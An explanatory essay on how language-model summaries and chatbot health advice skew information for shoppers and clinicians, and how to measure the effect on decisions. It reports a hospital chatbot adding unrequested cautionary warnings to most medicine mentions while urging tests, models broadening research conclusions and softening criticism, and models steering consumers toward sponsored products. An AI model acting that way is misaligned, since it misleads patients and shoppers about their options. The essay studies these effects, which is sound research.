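# How language models skew the information that consumers and clinicians see, and how to measure the effect on their decisions

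## What it means for a model to skew what people see

Large language models are computer programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. Online shops use them to condense customer reviews, hospitals use them to summarise patient records, and many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT health questions. In these settings, people read the model's output instead of material they would otherwise have read. The model skews what they see when its output differs systematically from a stated reference, such as the original text or the best available evidence. Researchers want to know how large these differences are and whether they change what people buy, believe or prescribe.

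*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) reprints an Amazon customer's review of a Samsung tablet, about 220 words long. The customer calls it "a fun, useful tablet for the price" and praises the wallpapers, home pages and apps. But the customer also complains that the 8 GB of storage barely holds the necessary apps, the extra storage is clumsy and works about half the time, the connection sometimes fails, and the battery drains fast. The customer is returning the tablet. A shop's model could summarise this review as "a fun, good-value tablet with lots of apps and easy customisation". Every word of that summary has a basis in the review, but a shopper who read nothing else would conclude that the reviewer liked the tablet.

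The actual summary, by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, was mostly negative instead, with half a sentence on the praise and the rest of its 45 words on the faults and the return. An automatic classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the researchers counted the pair as a change of tone. But whether a summary is skewed depends on what one compares it with, and this one was arguably right to be negative, since the customer did return the tablet.

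### From source text to outcome

A summary is only an early link in a longer chain:

source text → model output → what the person reads → judgement → decision → outcome

For the tablet, the judgement might be a rating out of five, the decision is whether to buy it, and the outcome is whether the buyer is happy with it or returns it. In medicine, the chain can begin with a patient's record or with general medical knowledge, which a model presents in a summary or a chatbot reply. The judgement is what the patient or clinician then thinks is wrong, the decision is a prescription or a test, and the outcome is the patient's health.

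A skew can disappear at any step between a model's output and a person's decision. Some people never use the model. In *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), only 17 percent of patients who were offered a chatbot before their appointments at a Chinese hospital used it. Others read the reviews as well as the summary, or have a doctor who disagrees with the chatbot. But a small skew can also be enough to sway someone who was already close to a decision. So a measurement at one step doesn't establish what happens at the next.

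In an early version of their paper, Alessa and colleagues measured how often models changed the tone of a text and assumed, based on older psychology research, that such changes would influence readers. When they submitted a revised version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), for open peer review, an anonymous reviewer pointed out that nobody could tell from the rate alone whether it was a problem, or whether 10 percent, for example, would be acceptable. The team then added an experiment in which altered summaries changed purchasing choices, but conceded that they still could not say how much alteration it takes to change a choice.

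### Four ways the content changes

Selection is the most obvious way a model skews what people see. A summary is shorter than its source, so the model has to leave things out, and sometimes its designers set the rule for what to omit. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for Amazon's review digests, which are short model-written summaries of many customer reviews that appear with the product under the words "Customers say". Amazon builds each digest only from themes that recur across several verified purchases. This keeps out one buyer's private grudge, but presumably it would also keep out a safety problem that only one buyer reported, such as a charger catching fire.

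Emphasis by position means that material gets more or less weight because of where it appears. The tablet review puts its praise first, so a model that gives more weight to the opening of a text will tend to produce the rosy version. If the customer had begun with the storage problem and ended with the wallpapers, the same model would have produced a gloomier summary of the same opinions. Position in the output matters too, because readers can more easily miss a drug's serious side effect in the ninth sentence of a chatbot's reply than in the first.

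Framing concerns tone and wording. "Only 8 GB of storage" and "8 GB of storage, fine for light use" describe the same component. Researchers seldom isolate wording this cleanly. They label the overall tone of the source and of the summary as positive, neutral or negative, and count a framing change wherever the labels differ. A study's single figure for framing can therefore also include changes of tone that come from selection. The imaginary one-line summary of the tablet, for example, would count as a framing change even though the model only left out the bad parts.

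Fabrication, which the technical literature usually calls hallucination, means adding something the source does not contain, such as "long battery life" for a tablet whose owner called it "a battery hog". When there is no source text, it means making a false statement about the world. Alessa and colleagues tested this second kind by asking models whether recent news events had happened. A model may deny a real event because it took place after the model's training ended. A user who already doubted the news then gets apparent confirmation, and a user with no prior opinion may defer to what looks like an authority.

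### Skewed compared with what?

At least three reference standards are in use, and they can disagree about the same output.

The source text is the natural standard for judging summaries of reviews and patient records. If a record lists a penicillin allergy and the summary omits it, anyone with both documents can see the omission. The source text is also the easiest standard to apply at scale, which is probably why so much of the measurement relies on it.

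A summary can also be judged against the best available evidence, which is a different standard from faithfulness to its source. Suppose that sellers have paid for a third of the reviews on a product page. A digest that represented all the reviews in proportion would be faithful to its source but would still mislead shoppers about the product. The real situation may be worse, since *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* found that digests gave fake reviews more than their share. A summary can also be less faithful to its source but closer to the evidence, as when a model summarises an old health leaflet and corrects an outdated dose without saying so. A patient would welcome the correction, but a historian of medicine, or a lawyer who needs to know what the leaflet contained, would not.

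A model can also skew what people see by leaning towards some courses of action and away from others, which Chen and colleagues call "directional" advice. In their hospital study, the chatbot attached warnings to most mentions of medicines, especially antibiotics and Traditional Chinese Medicine, but nearly always recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Each warning may well have been accurate, and overuse of such medicines is well documented. But unnecessary tests also cost money, and the chatbot rarely mentioned this. A patient could therefore read only true statements and still get an unbalanced view of the options. Whether that imbalance also departs from the best evidence depends on whether the particular patient needed the antibiotic, and Chen and colleagues decline to judge whether patients were better or worse off overall.

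The same anonymous reviewer also raised a more basic objection with Alessa and colleagues. Summarising means deciding what to stress and how to phrase it, so the reviewer considered some departures from the source to be ordinary editorial judgement rather than bias. The team replied that they had picked texts where such judgement should mostly not apply. They argued that a review is one person's verdict, so its summary should keep that person's sentiment, and that all parts of a news interview are equally valid. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, accepted the argument for reviews but rejected it for interviews, because if every part really mattered equally, "there would be no point in summarization".

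The chair's position seems right. Tone is a large part of what a product review communicates, so a summary that changes the tone loses part of the review's meaning. Interviews contain greetings, digressions and repetition, and a good summary should give these less room. The same rate of uneven coverage is therefore weaker evidence of skew for interviews than for reviews.

The reviewer also wanted a comparison with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues responded that no company could hire people to summarise at this scale, so what matters is whether the models' changes are acceptable in themselves. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to launch a feature, but it leaves open how much of the measured change comes from language models and how much would result from any attempt to cut 220 words to 45.

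### How readers respond

Several ideas from psychology explain why altered content might alter decisions.

A framing effect occurs when different wordings of the same facts and options lead people to choose differently. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic account in 1981. In a standard example, an operation tends to appeal more to patients who hear that 90 of 100 people survive it than to those who hear that 10 of 100 die.

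In psychology, primacy is people's tendency to give priority to whatever they meet first. Alessa and colleagues apply the term to models. A summary shows primacy bias when it reflects the beginning of its source more than the rest, so the distortion is in the text before anyone reads it. For example, a summary might describe a tablet's wallpapers at length and omit its storage because the wallpapers came first in the source.

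Anchoring is a reader's tendency to stay close to the first information received, even after more arrives. Suppose a shopper reads a glowing digest and thinks of a camera as worth four stars, then reads several angry reviews and comes down to three and a half. Another shopper who read the same text in the opposite order might have started at two stars and climbed only to two and a half. Anchoring doesn't require a fault in the model, since even a perfectly faithful digest can anchor a reader if the shop places it at the top of the page. Wang and colleagues designed their experiment around the effect of reading order.

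Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output with too little checking, even against contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, traces the idea to studies of aviation. In medicine, a radiologist might notice a suspicious shadow on a mammogram but sign the image off as benign because the software rated it so. A missing alert can do similar harm. In one small study that Sánchez discusses, radiology readers caught fewer of the cancers that the software had failed to flag when they had its prompts than when they read unaided. If that carries over to text, a clinician may not look for a problem that a model has left out of its summary of a patient's record.

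Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors given wrong advice did about equally badly whether they believed it came from an AI system or from a human expert.

### Error, accident and steering

Digests skew what people see when their errors tend in the same direction, so a single mistake doesn't establish skew. In 2023 TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report on Amazon's review digests, which were then new. One digest described an inversion table, a device for easing back pain, as a desk. That error leans in no particular direction, and most shoppers would notice it. In a subtler example from the same report, which PYMNTS also covered, the digest for a board game rated 4.7 stars mentioned mixed opinions on ease of use, although only about 1 percent of the reviews criticised it on that score. That could be chance,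 and it would take a large sample to show that digests in general inflate rare complaints. Anecdotes are a poor guide even to the direction of a skew. Sellers in 2023 complained that digests were too negative, whereas Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, found hotel digests to be more positive than the reviews behind them.

Skew can also be intentional. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that advanced models can steer consumers towards sponsored products, and a company could deploy a model for that purpose. Quan and Shen suspect that the skew in their hotel study was an unintended effect of training. Developers train models to be helpful, fluent and safe, which may also lead the models to soften criticism.

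The chatbot in the Chinese hospital falls between accidental and deliberate skew. Chen and colleagues attribute its caution about medicines to developers' fear of legal liability, and they note that OpenAI's published guidelines list protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its models' behaviour. So the caution was deliberate, but that does not mean anyone intended to send more patients for tests.

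Whether a skew is intentional may matter little to the reader. Quan and Shen explain that the US Federal Trade Commission considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material to a decision. The test does not require intent. Intent matters more for the remedy, because a company can stop steering people deliberately, but an unintended skew has to be found before anyone can correct it.

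The term "exposure bias" has two unrelated meanings. Alessa and colleagues use it for cases where a model filters content, so the user sees only part of it. In work on training language models, it refers to a difference between training and use that doesn't involve readers. During training, a model typically predicts each next word from a correct passage that someone else wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier words, including any mistakes, and the errors can build up.

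### How many people this reaches

There is fairly good data on how many people use AI for health questions. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29 percent use AI tools for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17 percent in June 2024. Chen and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of about 230 million people worldwide who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. Health care providers remain a far more common source. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by PBS, about two in ten US adults said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, while roughly 85 percent said the same of health care providers.

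Data on how many people read review digests are much poorer. Amazon introduced its digests in the United States in August 2023 and soon extended them to Britain, India, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but its announcement doesn't include the number of readers. The closest substitute is a 2025 Morning Consult poll, quoted by Quan and Shen, in which 58 percent of US adults said they refer to AI summaries when they search online. The poll covers all kinds of searches, so it is at best a rough guide to how many shoppers read a digest before they buy.

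## Measuring how far a summary departs from its source

Alessa and colleagues compared source and output using three numbers, all simple enough to work out by hand. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose tone differs from that of the source. The primacy score is the share of summaries that resemble the opening of the source noticeably more than its middle. Strict accuracy, which applies to news items instead of summaries, is the share of items for which a model both accepts the true version and rejects a negated copy.

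The team computed the framing-change fraction and the primacy score on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. To measure strict accuracy, they collected 2,801 political news items from outlets such as the BBC and Reuters, all from after the models' training ended, and compared the results with those for 2,700 articles from 2016 to 2020.

They began with four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, two of Meta's Llama 3 models and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. They later added Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Most were small or dated even in 2025, and none is close to the leading companies' models in late 2026. The rates below are therefore historical, but anyone could apply the same measures to a newer model.

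The reviews are also unusually long. The preprint describes them as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues told a peer reviewer that they had taken the 1,000 longest reviews under a cap of 4,000 tokens. (A token is a word or part of one, and English text averages about three-quarters of a word per token.) The reviews average 2,180 tokens, or about 1,600 words, far more than most customers write. The shortest has 790 tokens, or about 590 words. The tablet review that the team used as their showcase example has 220 words, too few to belong to this set, so either they took it from elsewhere or one of the descriptions of the sample is wrong.

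### Changes of tone

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the tone of every source text and summary. The framing-change fraction is the share of source-summary pairs in which the two labels differ.

Suppose a shop summarises five reviews, and three of the summaries keep the sentiment label of the original review. Of the other two, a positive review of a lamp gets a neutral summary, and a negative review of a headset gets a positive one. Two of the five labels have changed, so the fraction of changed labels is 40 percent. Both changes count equally, although the headset's summary reverses the customer's opinion and the lamp's only weakens it.

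A breakdown by type of change is therefore more informative than the total. Alessa and colleagues give one for their four original models. For the Amazon reviews it looks like this, in percent of all summaries:

| Source label → summary label | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive → neutral | 7.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 21.2 |
| Negative → neutral | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
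| Neutral → positive | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Negative → positive | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Neutral → negative | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Positive → negative | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| All changes | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 34.5 |

With every model, the most common change was from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9 percent of the reviews sound better and 8.1 percent sound worse, and Phi-3-mini made more than twice as many sound worse as better. These results are hard to reconcile with UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, which said that models introduce "a positive framing" into summaries. The press release was mainly about the team's purchase experiment, for which they had picked summaries with extreme changes of tone.

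There is still some evidence that the summaries skew positive. Complete reversals from negative to positive outnumbered the opposite kind with all four models. The percentages are also shares of all the reviews, so they depend on how many reviews were positive originally. The breakdown doesn't include that number, so any estimate is a guess. But if 750 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 negative, which would not be unusual for Amazon, GPT-3.5-turbo would have changed the tone of about 10 percent of the positive reviews and 35 percent of the negative ones. A shopper who wanted to hear from dissatisfied customers would then often get a milder version of their complaints, even though the changes cancel out overall.

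The rates on the interviews ranged from 21.9 to 26.2 percent, higher than on the reviews for every model except Phi-3-mini. About four in five of the changes on the interviews were from negative to neutral or the reverse.

A summary can become more neutral than its source in at least two ways. A model might give more room to a happy customer's minor complaints, or it might keep the same points and drop the enthusiasm. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) looked for the second, loss of emotion, and traced it to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards outputs that people rate highly. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and scored how emotional the summaries were before and after preference training. The variance of the scores fell by 30 to 40 percent, as the summaries clustered around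 a neutral tone. Three human raters who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the ones written after preference training more neutral.

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the drop in emotion mostly to a training penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. This explanation is less convincing than the drop itself. The earlier version was more emotional, so a stronger penalty should preserve emotion. In their results, emotion fell as the penalty grew stronger, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

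### Can the classifier be trusted?

A peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper pointed out that many texts mix praise and criticism, while the method gives each text a single label. The team replied by publishing the classifier's prompt, which asks for one of the three labels, and said that they were looking for broad shifts and would leave subtler ones to future work. That is a fair description of the measure, but "neutral" then covers both customers with no strong opinions and those with strong opinions on each side, such as the writer of the tablet review.

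Another reviewer objected to using one language model to judge others, since models with similar training might share blind spots. The team answered that GPT-4o-mini's classifications matched the customers' star ratings for 92 percent of 500 reviews. They counted one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive. The area chair accepted the use of models as judges as long as researchers are open about how they use them.

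Shared blind spots may be less of a problem than ordinary error. If no summary changed the tone of its source but the classifier mislabeled 8 percent of texts at random, the two labels would still differ for about 15 percent of pairs, because either the source or the summary could be mislabeled. Three of the four original models scored close to that on the Amazon reviews, between 14.5 and 16 percent.

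Some of the measured changes may still be real. A review that confuses the classifier will often have a summary that confuses it in the same way, so the labels still match. Star ratings are also an imperfect guide to what a customer wrote. But the 92 percent figure doesn't establish how reliable the classifier was in the study, because it comes from a test in which the classifier predicted star ratings for randomly chosen reviews. In the study, it labeled very long reviews, interviews and summaries. Human labels for a couple of hundred pairs would have shown how much of the 15 percent is real.

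Some studies check whether the gap they measure could be due to chance. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how much worse summaries of public opinion represent minority views than other views, then repeats the measurement on randomly drawn groups of opinions. The gap for minority views was 34.4 times as large as the gap for the random groups, so chance can't account for much of it.

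### Leaning towards the beginning

The primacy score relies on embeddings. An embedding model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, and a value of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts and computed the similarity of the summary to each part. A summary counts as biased if

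similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05

and the primacy score is the share of summaries that meet this condition.

The primacy score is the percentage of summaries that are more similar to the first third of their source than to the middle third by a large enough margin. In a set of four summaries, one with a similarity of 0.90 to the first third and 0.82 to the middle counts, because the difference is 0.08. One with 0.88 and 0.85 does not, because the difference is too small, and neither does one with 0.84 for both. The last, with 0.80 and 0.89, leans heavily towards the middle, but the score only measures a lean towards the beginning. The score for the set is one in four, or 25 percent. The measure leaves out the last third of each source. When a reviewer asked why, the team said they wanted to exclude any separate pull towards the end.

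The four original models scored between 5.4 and 7.6 percent on the Amazon reviews and between 4.0 and 6.1 percent on the interviews. One reviewer doubted that the effect was real because the average similarities for the beginning (0.828 to 0.860) and the middle (0.822 to 0.842) overlapped. Alessa and colleagues responded with paired tests, which compare the beginning and middle of the same text. The difference was far too consistent to be chance for every model they tested. The same reviewer called the 0.05 threshold arbitrary. The team agreed that it was "a simple heuristic" and listed it as a limitation.

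Two models can lean towards the beginning by nearly the same amount on average and still get very different primacy scores. On the Amazon reviews, the average difference between similarity to the beginning and similarity to the middle was 0.022 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.028 for Gemma 3 27B, but their primacy scores were 7.6 and 23.7 percent. When many summaries sit just below the cut-off, a slight shift moves many of them over it. The score also has a different weakness. Phi-3-mini's interview summaries had an average similarity of 0.828 to the beginning and 0.827 to the middle, yet 4.9 percent of them counted as biased. Perhaps a similar number leaned just as far towards the middle. (One of these figures may be a misprint, since the paired test found a large difference for the same model and texts.) Subtracting the summaries that lean towards the middle would give a better measure.

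The embeddings themselves may also favour the beginning of a text. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites research in which many embedding models gave too much weight to the first words of a passage. If that holds for the model used here, the numbers for a summary mostly reflect how the summary opens. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared five much newer language models with human writers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* and found that the models tend to keep their sources' order. A summary could therefore give equal space to all three parts of a review and still come out as closest to the first, because it begins with that part.

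Even with a perfect similarity measure, the primacy score can't distinguish a model that favours the opening because of its position from one that favours it because the main point is there. Reviewers often start with what the product is and whether they like it, and a good summary should include that. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to move the same content to different positions in the review.

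Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of order using news about abortion. Each of 40 sets contained one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Whatever an article's stance, the summary was closer to it in meaning when it came first than when it came second or third. The differences were modest, at 0.02 to 0.04 on the similarity scale, and position accounted for 4 to 7 percent of the variation. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support, showed no reliable effect. Ma tested one model on one topic, and moved whole articles instead of parts of a single text. Still, this is better evidence of a real bias toward the beginning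 than the primacy score, because the content stayed the same when the order changed.

### Why the published averages are higher

The preprint of July 2025 gives averages of 21.86 percent for framing changes and 5.94 percent for primacy. The version that Alessa and colleagues published in December gives 26.42 and 10.12 percent. Nothing had happened to the original models. A reviewer had asked why the study left out Qwen and Gemma, the team added one model from each family, and both had much higher rates:

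| Average over reviews and interviews | Original four models | Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing changes | 21.9% | 35.5% | 26.4% |
| Primacy | 5.9% | 18.5% | 10.1% |

Each headline figure is an unweighted average across every combination of model and type of text, so it depends on which ones the team tested. Adding two more models would have changed it again. A shop needs the figure for its own model on its own kind of text. Among the Amazon results alone, framing rates range from 14.5 percent for Llama-3-8B to 34.5 percent for Phi-3-mini.

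The added models were more recent than the other four, and Gemma was one of the largest in the study, so these results give no sign that better models automatically write more faithful summaries. But the added models' summaries resembled every part of the source more closely, perhaps because they were longer, and that may have affected the scores.

### True and negated news

For the news test, Alessa and colleagues paired every item with a version that states the opposite. For example, "the parliament passed the budget" would be paired with "the parliament did not pass the budget". The model labels each statement "true" or "false", and strict accuracy counts a pair only if both labels are right. This keeps a model from scoring well by favouring one answer. A model that always answers "true" would get every true item right but have a strict accuracy of zero, and tossing a coin would give 25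 percent on average.

The team ran this test on three of the models:

| Model | True items accepted | Negated items rejected | Strict accuracy | Strict accuracy, 2016–2020 news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 42% | 21% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 72% | 15% | 19% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9% | 98% | 8% | 12% |

On the recent news, all three models did worse than a coin flip. Llama-3-8B accepted most of the true items but also more than half of the negated ones, while Phi-3-mini rejected almost everything. Strict accuracy was only four or five points higher on news from 2016 to 2020, which the models' training data very likely covered, so most of the failure had little to do with the events being new.

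The published paper reports that models "hallucinate" on 60.33 percent of questions about recent news. That number matches the average share of true items that the models failed to accept, and it excludes the negated items. Phi-3-mini raises the average a great deal because it answered "false" nearly every time. The prompt allowed only two answers, so the model had no option to answer "I don't know." The headline of Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* also mentions an "alarming 60% hallucination rate", although the figure has nothing to do with summaries. The figure is also weak evidence about current chatbots, which can usually search the web for recent events.

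### Summaries by people

None of these measurements shows whether a person would have done better. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) includes a comparison with human writers for a different kind of skew. It examines whether models make research findings sound broader than the original papers do.

One example is a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original abstract reported that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses and the 26 weeks. A doctor who read only the summary might assume that the trial had established much more than it did.

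Peters and Chin-Yee classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a number or a word like "many", used the present tense where the past tense would tie the result to the people in the study, or recommended an action. They then compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of the summaries did. The model had broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed 3, a net increase of 45. Unlike the framing-change fraction, the net increase subtracts changes in one direction from changes in the other, so random errors in the two directions tend to cancel.

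The models differed enormously, and telling them to be accurate often made things worse. These are the shares of summaries with broad conclusions for the same medical abstracts, where 20 percent would match the originals:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
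| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The human-written summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, a service in which medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. Its summaries of 100 clinical articles were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely than the articles to contain them. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

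The odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, not probabilities, so the paper's phrase "nearly five times more likely" can overstate the difference. If half of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, this ratio would mean that about 83 percent of the model summaries did, which is a large gap but less than twice as many.

The human writers were a demanding standard. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office has more reason to exaggerate than a specialist who writes for colleagues, and that models might compare better with a press office. Some of the changes they counted are also slight, such as "is associated with" where the abstract had "was associated with", and they didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were false. But the comparison does answer the objection that any summary has to make editorial choices, because the Journal Watch writers shortened the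 same articles without broadening the findings much. It is still unknown whether people would also preserve the tone of a long Amazon review better than a model does.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison between summaries by newer models and summaries by people. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, which were among the strongest models in the first half of 2026, though several now have successors. The sources included very long documents, groups of related articles and texts in 24 languages. For each source, raters read one human summary and five model summaries without knowing which was which, scored them from 1 to 5 on several qualities and ranked them.

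The raters preferred the human summary to each model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. The human summary scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher for coherence. A reader who judges summaries by how smoothly they read could therefore easily choose the less faithful one. Liu and colleagues think this is why some earlier studies, which asked only for an overall preference, concluded that models were already as good as people.

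The researchers' results also depended on what they checked the summaries against. Human writers often add background that is true but absent from the source. On one collection of science news, the human summaries did worse than the average model's when the researchers counted everything outside the source as an error, but scored better when the researchers checked the claims against outside knowledge.

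*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) compares the passages that a model selects with those that readers chose to highlight. An old method that only counts frequent words agreed with readers half as much as a language model did. The paper also cites a study of 13 models whose selection of important information correlated only weakly with people's judgements. So readers may consider something important even if a model leaves it out of a summary.

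Neither paper measures changes in tone or uses product reviews. There is no figure directly comparable to the 26 percent from late 2025 for the models that shops can use now.

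## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect on decisions

Leaving a complaint out of a review summary, or softening its tone, matters to a shopper only if they would have decided differently after reading a summary that kept the complaint or the original tone. Suppose someone reads a summary of a headset's reviews and buys the headset. To know how the summary affected that decision, a researcher would have to know what the same person would have done after reading something else instead. Nobody can observe that, because the person has already read the summary.

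Researchers can isolate the effect of the texts by assigning them to people at random. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in budget, taste and distrust of online reviews, so a difference in how many buy must come from the texts or from chance. Researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

The experiment also needs a text to compare the summary with. Alessa and colleagues use the original text, and worry that people who read a summary will decide differently than if they had read the original. A faithful summary of the same length is an equally sensible comparison, but it answers a different question. A shop deciding whether to replace reviews with digests should compare the two, while a study of whether skew in the digests changes decisions should compare skewed digests with faithful ones.

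### Why two groups are not enough

An original review and a skewed summary differ in much more than skew. The summary is far shorter, and a long complaint may put readers off by its length alone or bore them into skipping the worst part. The summary is probably also better written, and readers may mistake smooth prose for reliable prose. If the summary is labeled as AI-generated, some readers will trust it more and others less.

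People also behave differently with these tools in ways that have little to do with skew. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a search tool based on a language model and others a traditional search engine. Those with the model finished their tasks faster and typed fewer but more complex queries. A difference between the two groups' decisions could therefore come from what they read or from how long they spent on it.

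A third group solves most of this. Here is an invented example with a mostly negative review of a headset:

| Text that the group reads | Share who would buy |
|---|---|
| Original review, 600 words | 50% |
| Faithful summary, 45 words, labelled as AI | 58% |
| Skewed summary, 45 words, labelled as AI | 75% |

Without the middle group, which reads the faithful summary, researchers would find a gap of 25 points and might attribute all of it to skew. With that group, they can attribute 8 points to shortening, polish and the label together, and 17 to the skew. Omitting the group can also lead them to underestimate the effect of skew. If only 45 percent had bought after the faithful summary, the skew would account for 30 points, more than the 25-point gap between the original and the skewed summary.

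Both summaries have the label, so its effect cancels out of the 17-point difference. To measure that effect, a researcher could add a fourth group that reads the faithful summary without the label.

The hard part is writing the faithful summary, which has to match the skewed one in length and style while keeping the balance of the review. People can disagree about what that balance is, so one approach is to have several people write summaries, ask raters who don't know the study's purpose whether each one gives the same impression as the review, and use two or three that pass. If the results depend heavily on which of these a participant read, the standard for "faithful" is too loose for the experiment.

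### Swapping texts between groups

The simplest design gives some people the original text and others the model's version, and measures the total effect of replacing one with the other. A shop would want to know this effect if its customers read either the reviews or the model's summary and nothing else. Alessa and colleagues used this design for their purchase experiment, which had no group that read faithful summaries.

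The result also depends on which texts the researchers swap. Alessa and colleagues picked extreme cases, in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review positive. This is a reasonable way to test whether a change of tone can affect a purchase, but it measures the effect of the worst summaries. The average effect must be smaller, because most summaries keep the tone of the review.

### Changing only the wording under study

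A more tightly controlled version of this design starts from one text and changes only the property being studied. Wang and colleagues rewrote real Amazon digests by hand to make positive and negative versions. For example, a camera's autofocus is fast in the positive version and slow in the negative one, while the order of topics and most of the sentence structure stay the same. If the team had asked a model to summarise good reviews for one version and bad reviews for the other, the two digests might have covered different features, making it impossible to tell whether readers were responding to the tone or to the choice of features.

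This design can also separate the effect of wording from the effect of selection, which are hard to tell apart in a study of real summaries. For the tablet, one pair of versions could differ only in how they describe the storage, and another pair only in whether they mention it. In medicine, some doctors could receive a record summary with a line about kidney disease, while others receive the same summary without that line.

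The design is more precise but can be less realistic. Models rarely turn every piece of praise in a digest into its opposite, so the two versions differ more than the digests shoppers normally see. The comparison also has no midpoint unless the researchers add one. If 70 percent of shoppers buy after reading the positive version and 40 percent after the negative one, the gap is 30 points, but the researchers can't tell whether a fair digest would have led 45 percent or 65 percent to buy.

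### Ratings before and after each source

Researchers can also ask the same person for a rating several times. Wang and colleagues' participants rated a product after seeing its description, again after either the digest or a set of customer reviews, and a third time after whichever of the two they had not yet seen. Chance decided which came first. The measure is:

directional influence = (rating after the source − rating before it) × direction of the source

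The direction is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one, so a positive result always means that the person moved in the source's direction.

In an invented example, a shopper rates a kettle 3 out of 5 after reading its description. A negative digest lowers the rating to 2, so the digest's directional influence is (2 − 3) × −1 = 1. Four enthusiastic reviews then raise the rating to 4, so their influence is (4 − 2) × 1 = 2. If the shopper had started at 5, a positive digest would score 0 however persuasive it was, because the rating could not go any higher. Wang and colleagues therefore include the earlier rating in their statistical models.

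Because each person serves as their own baseline, differences in taste matter less. But the measure captures the effect of adding a source to what someone has already read, not the effect of reading it instead of something else. Asking for a rating three times may also change the answers, because some people will stick to their first rating to look consistent and others will guess that they are supposed to react to each new text.

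Ratings may drift for reasons unrelated to the sources. For example, people might become slightly more critical each time they look at a product. With equal numbers of positive and negative digests, this drift cancels out of the average directional influence, but it still distorts a comparison between the two kinds by making negative digests look stronger and positive ones weaker. Researchers could measure the drift by having a separate group rate the product twice with nothing new in between.

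### Planted errors in a model's advice

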